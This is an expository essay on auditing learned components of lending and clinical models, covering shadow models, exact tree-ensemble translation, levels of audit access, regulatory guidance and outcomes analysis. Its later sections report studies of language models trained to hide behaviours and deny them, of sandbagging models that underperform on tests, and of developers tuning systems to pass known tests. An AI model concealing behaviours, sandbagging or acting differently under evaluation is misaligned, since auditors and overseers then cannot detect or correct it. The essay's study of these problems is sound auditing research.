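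The paper's lending example is closer to the invented pipeline. Tan and colleagues used public data from Lending Club, an online lender, on its loans from 2007 to 2011. In the outcome model, a mortgage added more to the risk of default in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than it did from 2009 on. The effect was much smaller in the mimic model, which could mean that the lender was slow to update its scores. A readable shadow can show such a difference without the auditor suspecting it beforehand. Tan and colleagues count this as a key advantage, because many other audits test only one or two characteristics picked in advance.

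### Fitting from queries, with 32 stroke models

An auditor who can submit queries can invent two applicants who differ in a single respect, rather than having to find such a pair among past applicants. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much such queries can reveal. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, to train four kinds of model, each in two versions. One version predicted death within six months, and the other predicted death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, for a total of 32 models.

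The flaws changed the model's log-odds of death. Some lowered them by 1.0 for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. That turns a 20% risk into 8%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness seemed to protect patients, or added a sudden step, such as 1.0 for everyone over 69.

The auditor was OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra. It could vary 25 inputs through a tool that returned only predictions, and it audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. A typical run took 16 minutes. Each reply had to contain a fitted shadow model and a list of problems, and a program checked both against rules Liu and Yang had set beforehand. For comparison, they also fitted a simpler shadow model themselves, as an analyst might.

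| Kind of model | $R^2$, language model's shadow | $R^2$, analyst's shadow | Language model's average error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 |
| Additive model | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 |

These shadows are faithful on average, though less so for the neural networks. An error of 0.269 would move a default estimate of 0.10 to about 0.08 or 0.13, enough to change the outcome for an applicant. The shadows are also long, with a median of 128 terms for the language model's and 42 for the analyst's. About a fifth of the terms in the language model's shadows are products of two inputs. The extra terms alone may explain some of the extra fidelity. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand such a formula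 at a glance.

The language model found the planted flaw in all three runs on 23 of the 24 flawed models. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first among the problems it found.

The rest of the list was much less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something real that was too small to pass, usually a small step in a tree-based model, whose predictions consist of steps anyway. Some held for certain patients but not on average. The remaining failures, 15% of the checkable reports, described problems that the program could not find in the model. Clean models had an average of 17 reported problems and flawed models had 10, so you can't judge how bad a model is from the length of its list.

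A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had to supply its own. But the language model's prompt named the same three kinds, so the experiment does not show what the model would find without that hint. Tan and colleagues claimed that the advantage of readable shadows was finding faults that nobody has described in advance, which this study does not test.

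It also does not show that the flaws were visible in the shadow models. The language model may have found the flaws through its queries and written the formula separately. Nobody gave the 128 terms to a person and asked what was wrong with the model.

A faithful shadow reproduces any noise that the model has learned. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships that the language model had extracted from the clean models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. An auditor who wants to know about borrowers, and not just about the lender's component, has to check any relationships the shadow suggests against data.

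Queries seem to be enough to fit a shadow model. In Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which used simulated patients, the same language model recovered a planted relationship in all 12 runs where it could only query the network. Six of those runs were on networks with 38,401 parameters.

### Exact translation of tree ensembles

An auditor with access to the contents of a tree ensemble can build an exact shadow model of it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and each route through it ends in a prediction, called a leaf. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees by vote. The questions compare inputs with thresholds, so together the thresholds divide the possible applications into a finite, though possibly enormous, number of boxes, and the ensemble gives the same answer everywhere inside a box.

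*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) uses this fact to compute the smallest single tree that classifies every possible input as the ensemble does. The tree has perfect fidelity by construction, even on inputs nobody has tested.

The main drawback of combining several trees into a single tree is size. Suppose three trees decide by majority vote whether to reject an applicant, and each tests one thing: missed payments, time in the current job or the debt-to-income ratio. A single tree can test the first two, stop if the results agree and otherwise test the third. It has six leaves, the same as the three small trees together. For a majority vote of $2k+1$ separate tests, the single tree needs $\binom{2k+2}{k+1}$ leaves. That is 20 leaves for five tests and 705,432 for 21 tests, whereas the 21 small trees have 42 leaves between them.

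*On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single tree with at most $(s+1)^\ell - 1$ questions can reproduce any ensemble of $\ell$ trees with at most $s$ questions each, because one can attach a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the last. It also constructs datasets that such an ensemble can classify but no single tree with fewer than roughly $(s/2)^{\ell/2}$ questions can. In the worst case, the size of the single tree therefore grows exponentially with the number of trees in the ensemble, whatever method is used to build it.

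Results can be better on real data. Vidal and colleagues translated forests of ten trees, with at most eight leaves per tree, on six datasets. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of the datasets and for all six together. FICO is a credit-scoring company.

| Dataset | Forest | Exact tree with the fewest leaves | Exact tree with the least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
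| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 227 | 567 | 33 |

On the COMPAS and FICO data, the smallest exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest, so the translation makes the model simpler. On the breast cancer data, the tree has almost 15 times as many leaves as the forest. The last column shows the tree's size after Vidal and colleagues remove every question that separates no training cases. Many of these questions concern impossible or very rare combinations, such as a pregnant man. Removing them hardly changes accuracy, but the pruned tree is no longer an exact translation, so an auditor who uses it is again relying on an approximation.

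Finding the smallest tree is also NP-hard, as Vidal and colleagues prove, so in practice the time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The smallest breast cancer tree took 23 minutes to find with only nine inputs. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers for one standard class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

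Later work mostly keeps the ensemble and makes it smaller. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) choose and reweight a few of the original trees so that they match the whole ensemble on a list of cases. Their algorithm then searches all possible inputs for a case on which the two versions differ. If it finds one, it adds the case to the list and tries again. If none exists, the search proves that the two always classify alike. In an audit of the communications network's spreadsheet, such a search would have found the inputs on which the two models differ, without any guessing. The method shrank ensembles of 50 trees to 13 on the COMPAS data and 16 on the FICO data, but only to 35 on a dataset about houses.

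The invented lender compares a probability with two thresholds, so a compressed model must preserve the original's probabilities as well as its classifications. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, point out that earlier exact methods do not guarantee that the probabilities stay the same. Their method does, and it removes more than 15% of the leaves from many small ensembles. That saves computing time, but a person who could not read the original probably could not read the compressed version either.

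*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) gets more compression by guaranteeing agreement only on plausible inputs for which the original ensemble gives a confident answer. The paper argues that equally accurate models disagree about borderline cases anyway, so there is little point in preserving one model's choices. This makes sense for someone who wants a fast replacement, but it suits an auditor less well, because borderline applicants are the ones for whom a small error changes the decision.

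Neural networks have no comparable translation. Vidal and colleagues thought exact fidelity was typically unattainable for these networks. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that remove some units from certain networks without changing any prediction, but the result is still a neural network.

### Reading the shadow for faults

In the "control around" method for spreadsheets, the auditor builds the shadow model from an independent rule and investigates wherever its results differ from the spreadsheet's. A fitted shadow is instead built to match the learned component's outputs as closely as possible. The remaining differences mostly show where the shadow is too simple, as with the straight line in the missed-payments example. A tree that reproduces an ensemble exactly will always give the same outputs, even if the ensemble treats applicants badly. The auditor therefore can't rely on mismatches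 to find problems and has to read the shadow itself for anything that should not be there.

To judge what the shadow model shows, an auditor needs some idea of what the component should be doing. The law or the credit policy may forbid the use of an input. General knowledge of lending suggests that more missed payments should not lower the predicted risk. Tan and colleagues' outcome model, fitted to what borrowers did, provides another standard. They also recommend fitting the shadow model with inputs that the component never received, such as race. If the curve for race is not flat, the scores differ by race in a way that the shadow model's other inputs do not explain, even though the lender left race out.

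This reading is difficult when the shadow model is long. Liu and Yang's results suggest that a language model can help but will also raise many false or trivial alarms. They propose that the language model should only suggest faults, and that a program should test each suggestion on the audited model before a person sees it. These tests are easy to run because they need only more queries.

In the missed-payments example, the shadow with a step has perfect fidelity and contains a jump of 0.8 at the third missed payment. A few more queries would confirm that the component also has this jump, with its estimate rising from 10% for two missed payments to 27% for three. To find out whether the jump is a fault, the auditor has to look at the lender's past loans. If borrowers with two and three missed payments defaulted at about those rates, the jump is justified. If the two groups defaulted equally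 often, the component is wrong about at least one of them, and the shadow reproduces the error.

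## The case for inspecting the system itself, and the reply that outputs are enough

A fitted shadow is built only from the learned component's inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such evidence is too weak for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need to see the system's internals and the records of its development. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their outputs, read the paper hoping to learn what more she could do with better access. She rejects all five of the paper's objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

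### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish five levels of access. The last column applies them to the invented lender.

| Access | What the auditor can do | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs | Send in applications and read the decisions |
| Grey-box | See some internal information too | Also read the default estimate behind each decision |
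| De facto white-box | Run any test on the internals, without copying the parameters | Send test programs for the lender to run on its own servers |
| White-box | See all the internals and train the model further | Read every parameter of the learned component |
| Outside-the-box | See information about development and use | Read the developers' notes, the code and the file of past loans |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels, since an auditor could receive every past loan without being able to submit a single application.

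Companies worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run tests through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. Other industries already allow on-site inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. But when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside testers of the most advanced AI models had received little more than black-box access, as far as the public knew. The paper suggests that developers have reasons besides secrecy to limit access, because an auditor who sees more may also find poor performance or careless risk management.

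### What outputs can establish

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues conclude that such audits cannot produce an understanding that generalises. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule out others without further assumptions.

The lender's logistic regression with one input shows how much an assumption can add. If the auditor asks for the estimates for zero and one missed payment and gets 12.8% and 18.8%, it can't tell from these alone what the estimate would be for ten. But if the auditor also knows that the component is a logistic regression with this single input, the two estimates determine both parameters. The log-odds are −1.92 and −1.46, so $b = -1.92$ and $w = 0.46$, and the auditor can calculate the estimate for any number of missed payments. Without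 knowing the design, the auditor could not be sure of the estimates for untested inputs, however many queries it made. Knowing the design of a large neural network helps much less, because millions or billions of parameters remain to be determined.

O'Neil answers that she uses historical data instead of guessing at inputs. She gets all she can, from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist, and looks at how a system treated actual people. This meets the objection if the auditor wants to know how the lender has treated its applicants. Real records are valuable because they can contain cases that no designer of test transactions had imagined, such as the loans with negative balances at Mair's bank.

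Historical data are less useful for detecting the failures that most concern Casper and colleagues, such as inputs that an attacker designs to fool the system, or backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Past records contain these only if somebody has already used them. O'Neil also dismisses "understanding" as an unattainable goal, arguing that even the programmers don't understand their algorithms. That is too strong for a model with two parameters, but fairer for large networks, where Casper and colleagues themselves call thorough analysis an open challenge.

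Their paper also warns that black-box results can mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. O'Neil replies that an auditor doesn't need to care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on a battery of tests. For a requirement about outcomes, I think this answer depends mostly on the word "consistently". A biased rule can pass because its effects happen to cancel among this year's applicants, much as the two errors in the network spreadsheet cancelled until traffic on route B changed. Repeated testing would probably catch this eventually, but only after the mix of applicants had changed and the lender had treated some of them badly.

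Developers who know the tests in advance can also adjust the system's answers on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. O'Neil's post does not address this directly, but her use of past decisions gives some protection, because a company cannot easily change decisions that its customers have already received.

### Whether something is wrong, and where

O'Neil concedes two of the objections: black-box access prevents an auditor from studying components separately, and it gives little help with repairs. She denies that either is a flaw. In her view, an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where. If an algorithm treats black patients badly, as the health company Optum's did, the audit's purpose is to find that out.

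This changes the question from diagnosis to detection. The change seems right for repairs because, as O'Neil points out, an auditor who also earned money from fixing systems would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

The reply that outputs are enough works less well for components, because a company can make claims about a single component. The invented lender says that it rejects every applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is above 0.45. Suppose the affordability test has stopped working, and an applicant with a ratio of 0.50 gets a default estimate of 0.25. The pipeline still rejects the application, but at the fourth step instead of the second. An auditor who sees only the final decision can't tell that the affordability test is broken. To find out, the auditor has to separate the test from the rest of the pipeline or find an applicant with a ratio above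 0.45 and a low default estimate.

The remaining objection is that inputs and outputs alone don't reliably explain individual decisions. Casper and colleagues report that explanations built this way often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and that adversaries can exploit the methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. A shadow model supplied by the audited party needs the same caution, since that party may have chosen it to make the system look good. O'Neil thinks explanations are almost always nonsense and recommends testing for harm instead.

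That also changes the question, which an auditor can't always do. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation. A rejected applicant could not learn the lender's reason from approval rates for different groups.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two, considering black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit but not always enough. They start from the fact that the same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the design, the starting values and other choices. Suppose an auditor finds very few young borrowers in the lender's training file. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish how the component treats young applicants. The component's estimate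 for a 19-year-old is direct evidence, because it comes from the system the lender uses.

The same reasoning applies to the training procedure and to the design without its parameters. It does not favour outputs over parameters, though, since both belong to the particular model under audit. Cen and Alur prefer to start with outputs for practical reasons. Black-box access exposes fewer trade secrets, the same audit works on systems with different designs, and the auditor can test situations that have not come up yet. This kind of audit also suits AI systems better than people. To test a firm's human recruiters this way, an auditor would have to gather them all to assess a set of applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

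Cen and Alur call the results of black-box AI audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the same version that customers get and that version does not behave differently when tested. They list manipulation by developers among the problems that still need work.

They also give an example of what the training procedure can reveal. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's news feed algorithm gave "reactions" such as the angry emoji five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify them, although the weights alone would not have shown how the feed behaved.

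To decide how much access an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function $g$ of the system $f$, so that the system complies when $g(f) \le 0$. For example, a rule might say that the lender's approval rates for two groups, $a_1$ and $a_2$, may differ by at most 5 percentage points:

$$g(f) = |a_1 - a_2| - 0.05$$

The rates are for the whole population of applicants, but the auditor sees only a sample. So the auditor has to start by presuming either that the lender complies or that it doesn't, and keep that presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it.

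Suppose the auditor has 200 applications from each group, and the lender approved 60% of one group and 52% of the other. With the common 5% limit on false rejections, the auditor would need a gap of about 13 points to reject a presumption of compliance, so the 8-point gap is too small. But if the auditor presumes that the lender breaks the rule, 200 applications per group are too few to clear the lender, even if the two approval rates were identical. With 5,000 applications from each group, a gap of 8 points would be enough to find a violation, and a gap below about 3 points would be enough to clear the lender.

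Whether the auditor presumes compliance therefore affects how much data a company wants to hand over. If the auditor presumes that a lender is compliant, the lender gains by releasing as little as possible. Cen and Alur make this criticism of New York City's law on hiring software, which calls for statistically significant audits without stating the presumption. The same problem affects O'Neil's method, because historical data usually come from the company under audit.

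For a rule about approval rates, a large enough sample of decisions is all the evidence the auditor needs, and the parameters would add nothing. Other rules concern the worst case:

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

$\ell$ measures how bad the output is for input $x$, $S$ is the set of inputs that the rule covers, and $\eta$ is the worst result the rule permits. An auditor can prove a violation with one bad output, but can't prove compliance from a sample of good ones without assuming something about the untested inputs. Much of O'Neil's disagreement with Casper and colleagues comes from this difference. She mostly tests how a system treats groups of people, while they want to rule out rare and serious failures.

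### Experiments with and without internal access

In their study with simulated patients, Liu and Yang tested whether seeing a network's parameters helps an auditor. They gave neural networks with a planted relationship to GPT-6 Astra, a language model, under three conditions. In the first, GPT-6 Astra could read the parameters but had no tool for running calculations. In the second, it had a calculator loaded with the parameters. In the third, the calculator contained only a function that returned the network's predictions.

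Without a calculator, the language model recovered the planted relationship from the network's parameters in all 12 runs on networks with 353 parameters. It became unreliable at 3,457 parameters, where it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 parameters, and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. However, access to the parameters made no measurable difference, as the model estimated the strength of the relationship about as accurately from the network's predictions alone.

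In an experiment that more closely resembles a real audit, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home and nobody recorded the outcome. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low, enough to turn a 20% risk into 5%. When given a calculator, the language model found the group in all six runs, three with access to the network's parameters and three without. Its only false alarm on an unbiased network came in a run with the parameters. A script that used only the network's predictions found the group in under a second, but it put the age boundary at 70, and Liu and Yang knew what form the bias took when they designed its search.

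Neither kind of access could have shown why the estimates were low, because women farmers over 65 might really have had better chances of survival. An auditor could learn that some deaths went unrecorded only by asking how the hospital collected its data, which requires outside-the-box access.

Repair was the only task that required the parameters, and the language model did worst at it. When Liu and Yang named the group and asked for an increase of exactly 1.6 in its log-odds, the runs with a calculator produced an increase of about 1.5 but also shifted other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average. A simple script did slightly better. The experiment therefore supports both Casper and colleagues' point that repairs need internal access and O'Neil's point that an auditor can find a problem without being able to fix it.

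These networks were small, with at most 20 inputs, and the problems had simple forms. Liu and Yang also cite Nusrat and Nusrat's study of radiotherapy-planning networks, in which an auditor with a limited number of queries and no calculator did worse by querying the networks than by reading their parameters. Liu and Yang suggest that how many queries and how much computation the auditor can use matter more than whether the auditor can see the parameters.

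Language models are a harder case because they have billions of parameters and accept any text as input. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a language model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

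The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools worked from outputs and reached 51.6% to 58.0%. Tools that used the models' internals helped only with some models. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the most effective training against confession. One of these tools, which altered a model's internals to make its answers more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then reported faults they did not have.

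Individual cases were less one-sided. In one version of the test, the auditor using chat alone found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, in 1 run out of 16. Two of the internal tools raised this to 8 and 14 runs, and two of the output tools raised it to 15.

The benchmark is good evidence that internal access does not automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence that outputs are enough. The black-box tools let the auditor control the model in ways that past records alone would not allow, such as by choosing the first words of its answer. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model displayed its hidden behaviour in its outputs, so the test excludes faults that ordinary use never brings out. The auditor also often failed to use evidence that a tool had given it, so a more capable auditor might get more out of the same internal tools.

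Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar auditing game with human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Four teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. With so few teams, such a game can show that auditors can find a hidden objective, but not how much each form of access helps.

According to the same review, black-box access was not enough in another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The auditors had to identify models that scored below their real ability on tests. This is hard to detect from outputs because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or conceals it. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to give reliable detection rates.

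### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some outside evaluators now have much more than black-box access at two of the largest AI companies, partly because evaluators want to examine the company as well as its finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version come too late for dangers that arise during development or while a company uses a model internally. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A shadow model would not help with these risks, because it reproduces only the system's outputs.

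In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its employees'. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or might help malicious actors. Evaluators would instead study the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six-person team has company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

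METR's reviews show how its access has changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under the earlier terms and relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers also had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing their conclusions would not show what the extra data contributed.

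OpenAI made a more limited arrangement in November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's access has a defined scope, and Apollo may publicly explain its limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

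Giving evaluators deeper access does not let the public see the same evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check that material. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were uncertain.

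## The case for rebuilding the explicit parts and testing the learned part separately

An auditor who can see the values that pass between the steps of a pipeline can use different methods for different steps. At the invented lender, the auditor can rebuild the four explicit steps, as Mair did with payrolls, and check the learned default estimate against whether borrowers later defaulted. This approach needs more than black-box access because, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, an auditor who sees only final decisions can't study components separately.

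### A stage-by-stage audit of the lender

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the lender to log the inputs and every intermediate value for each application: the debt-to-income ratio, the result of the affordability test, the default estimate, the decision and the credit limit.
2. Rebuild the explicit steps from the credit policy, without copying the lender's code.
3. Feed the logged default estimates into the rebuilt decision step, so that the shadow model never has to produce an estimate of its own.
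4. Compare the two versions case by case at every step.
5. Find the reason for each difference, add it to the shadow model and run the comparison again.

The log has to keep enough decimal places. If it stores an estimate of 0.0996 as 0.10, the shadow will refer the applicant to staff even though the pipeline correctly approved the application.

Suppose the auditor does this for 10,000 applications. The log gives ratios to two decimal places, and the shadow's ratios match them after the same rounding. However, 52 applications pass the affordability test in the pipeline and fail it in the shadow. Of these, 15 get the same final decision, because their default estimates are above 0.20 and the pipeline rejects them at the fourth step. The other 37 get different final decisions. All 52 have unrounded ratios between 0.450 and 0.455.

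One of the 37 applicants earns 4,000 a month and pays 1,812 on debts, a ratio of 0.453. The pipeline rounds this to 0.45, which does not exceed the ratio limit of 0.45. The default estimate is 0.08, so the applicant gets a loan with a limit of 12,000. The shadow uses the unrounded ratio and rejects the application. Once the auditor adds the rounding to the shadow, all 52 differences disappear, which confirms that rounding caused them. If any had remained, the auditor would have had to look for a second cause.

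The comparison can't show whether the rounding is a mistake. The policy's writers may have intended a two-decimal ratio, in which case the error is in the auditor's shadow model. Only the lender can decide that, but it now knows that the question affects 37 decisions.

Some faults leave gaps in the log. If the programmer had used income after tax, the pipeline would have rejected some applicants at the second step whom the shadow model passes. The learned component would not have run on their applications, so there would be no estimate to feed into the later steps. The auditor would have to ask the lender to run the component on those applications, or report that the correct decisions for them are unknown.

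### Wrong scores and perfect agreement

Suppose every default estimate is half of what it should be. An applicant with a 16% risk of default gets an estimate of 0.08, and the pipeline approves the loan instead of referring the application to staff. The shadow reads 0.08 from the log and approves the loan too.

This happens whatever is wrong with the estimates. Let $r$ be the ratio, $s$ the logged estimate and $g$ the pipeline's decision rule, with $r'$ and $g'$ for the shadow's versions. The auditor compares

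$$g(r, s) \quad \text{with} \quad g'(r', s)$$

The same $s$ appears on both sides, so if the explicit steps match, the decisions match for every value of $s$, even if the lender has replaced the learned component with a random number generator. Agreement is therefore good evidence about the explicit steps, but it provides none about the estimates.

### The April 2026 guidance for US banks

US bank regulators make a similar distinction between formulas and models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued new guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's letter, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations,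 and deterministic rules that aren't based on such theories.

By this definition, the lender's default estimate comes from a model and its debt-to-income ratio does not. The 0.45 limit may or may not come from one, depending on whether someone derived it from a statistical study of past loans. A bank whose validation team examines only what counts as a model could miss the rounding problem, unless someone else checks the explicit steps.

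The agencies describe three kinds of evidence for models: an assessment of the design, outcomes analysis and continued monitoring. They accept that evaluating a model's theory is not always practical, and suggest benchmarking against other models as one alternative. Benchmarking suits a learned component because no theory prescribes its parameter values. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

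The April guidance covers ordinary machine learning but not generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued in November, is meant mainly for those systems ("super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI). The OCC suggests that banks could classify risk by the consequences of a failure instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may then be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The same reasoning applies to the lender's affordability test, which can reject an applicant without any input from the learned component.

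### Outcomes analysis, benchmarking and monitoring

Outcomes analysis can expose the halved estimates that the shadow model missed. Suppose 4,000 of the applicants got loans. A year later, the lender can compare the number of defaults in each group with the expected number, which is the sum of the group's estimates.

| Default estimate | Loans | Defaults expected | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|---|
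| Below 0.05 | 2,000 | 60 | 121 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 1,600 | 120 | 238 |
| 0.10 to 0.20, approved by staff | 400 | 60 | 75 |

If the average estimate of 0.03 in the first row were right, the number of defaults would typically vary by about $\sqrt{2000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 8$ through chance, so 121 is far too many for chance to explain. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a component that was accurate in normal years can look badly wrong.

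The estimates in the last row are just as bad as the others, but they look better because staff turned down the riskiest of the applicants they reviewed. If the estimates had been accurate, this selection would have made them look too high.

Benchmarking needs a second model that estimates the same thing, such as a credit bureau's score. The auditor can use disagreements between the two to decide where to look, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, since neither is a specification. Suppose 300 borrowers had estimates below 0.10 from the lender's component and above 0.20 from the benchmark. If 66 of them (22%) defaulted, the benchmark was closer. The auditor can't make this check for applicants whom the component rejected and the benchmark would have approved, because they never had a loan to repay. Agreement is weak evidence if both models learned from similar data, because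 they could share the same errors.

Monitoring compares the component with its own past. If the average estimate jumps from 0.09 to 0.13 in a week, the cause may be a new kind of applicant or a broken data feed, and the lender can investigate long before any of the new borrowers has had time to default. But a component that has been wrong since its first day will look stable. Averages can also stay steady while a few serious failures occur. The OCC's framework suggests that monitoring may cover rare harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

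### Applicants who never got a loan

The biggest limitation of outcomes analysis in lending is that it covers only the people the lender approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing a credit algorithm on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. If a component greatly overstates the risk of lending to a group such as seasonal workers, the lender rejects them and never gets the repayment records that would have shown the mistake.

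Data from a German bank illustrate the size of the gap. The bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) ended in default. Without further assumptions, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anything from 1.7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if all of them would have defaulted.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses these data. (A shadow variable is a statistical device for handling missing data and is unrelated to shadow models.) The reanalysis first reproduced an earlier study, matching all 41 coefficients of that study's model of the bank's acceptance decisions to three decimal places. It also found two mistakes in the original data preparation, one in the coding of age and one in a variable whose categories differed between the files of accepted and rejected applicants. Neither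 changed the conclusions. Rebuilding the explicit steps confirmed the calculations and found data-handling mistakes, roughly as one would hope, but it could not show whether the other 5,780 applicants would have repaid.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to loans. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper, the lender approves 250 of them, and half of those default. One model predicts that nobody will default, and another that everybody will. On the lender's records, each is wrong half the time. If all 750 rejected applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 125 applicants and the second for 875. If all 750 would have defaulted, these numbers are reversed. The records fit both possibilities, so they can't show which model is better.

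An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that rejected applicants are not too different from approved ones. Mansouri limits the odds of the outcome among hidden cases to between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times the odds among observed cases with the same characteristics. If a share $p$ of the approved applicants defaulted, the share $p_0$ of similar rejected applicants who would have defaulted satisfies

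$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)} \;\le\; p_0 \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma p}{1 - p + \Gamma p}$$

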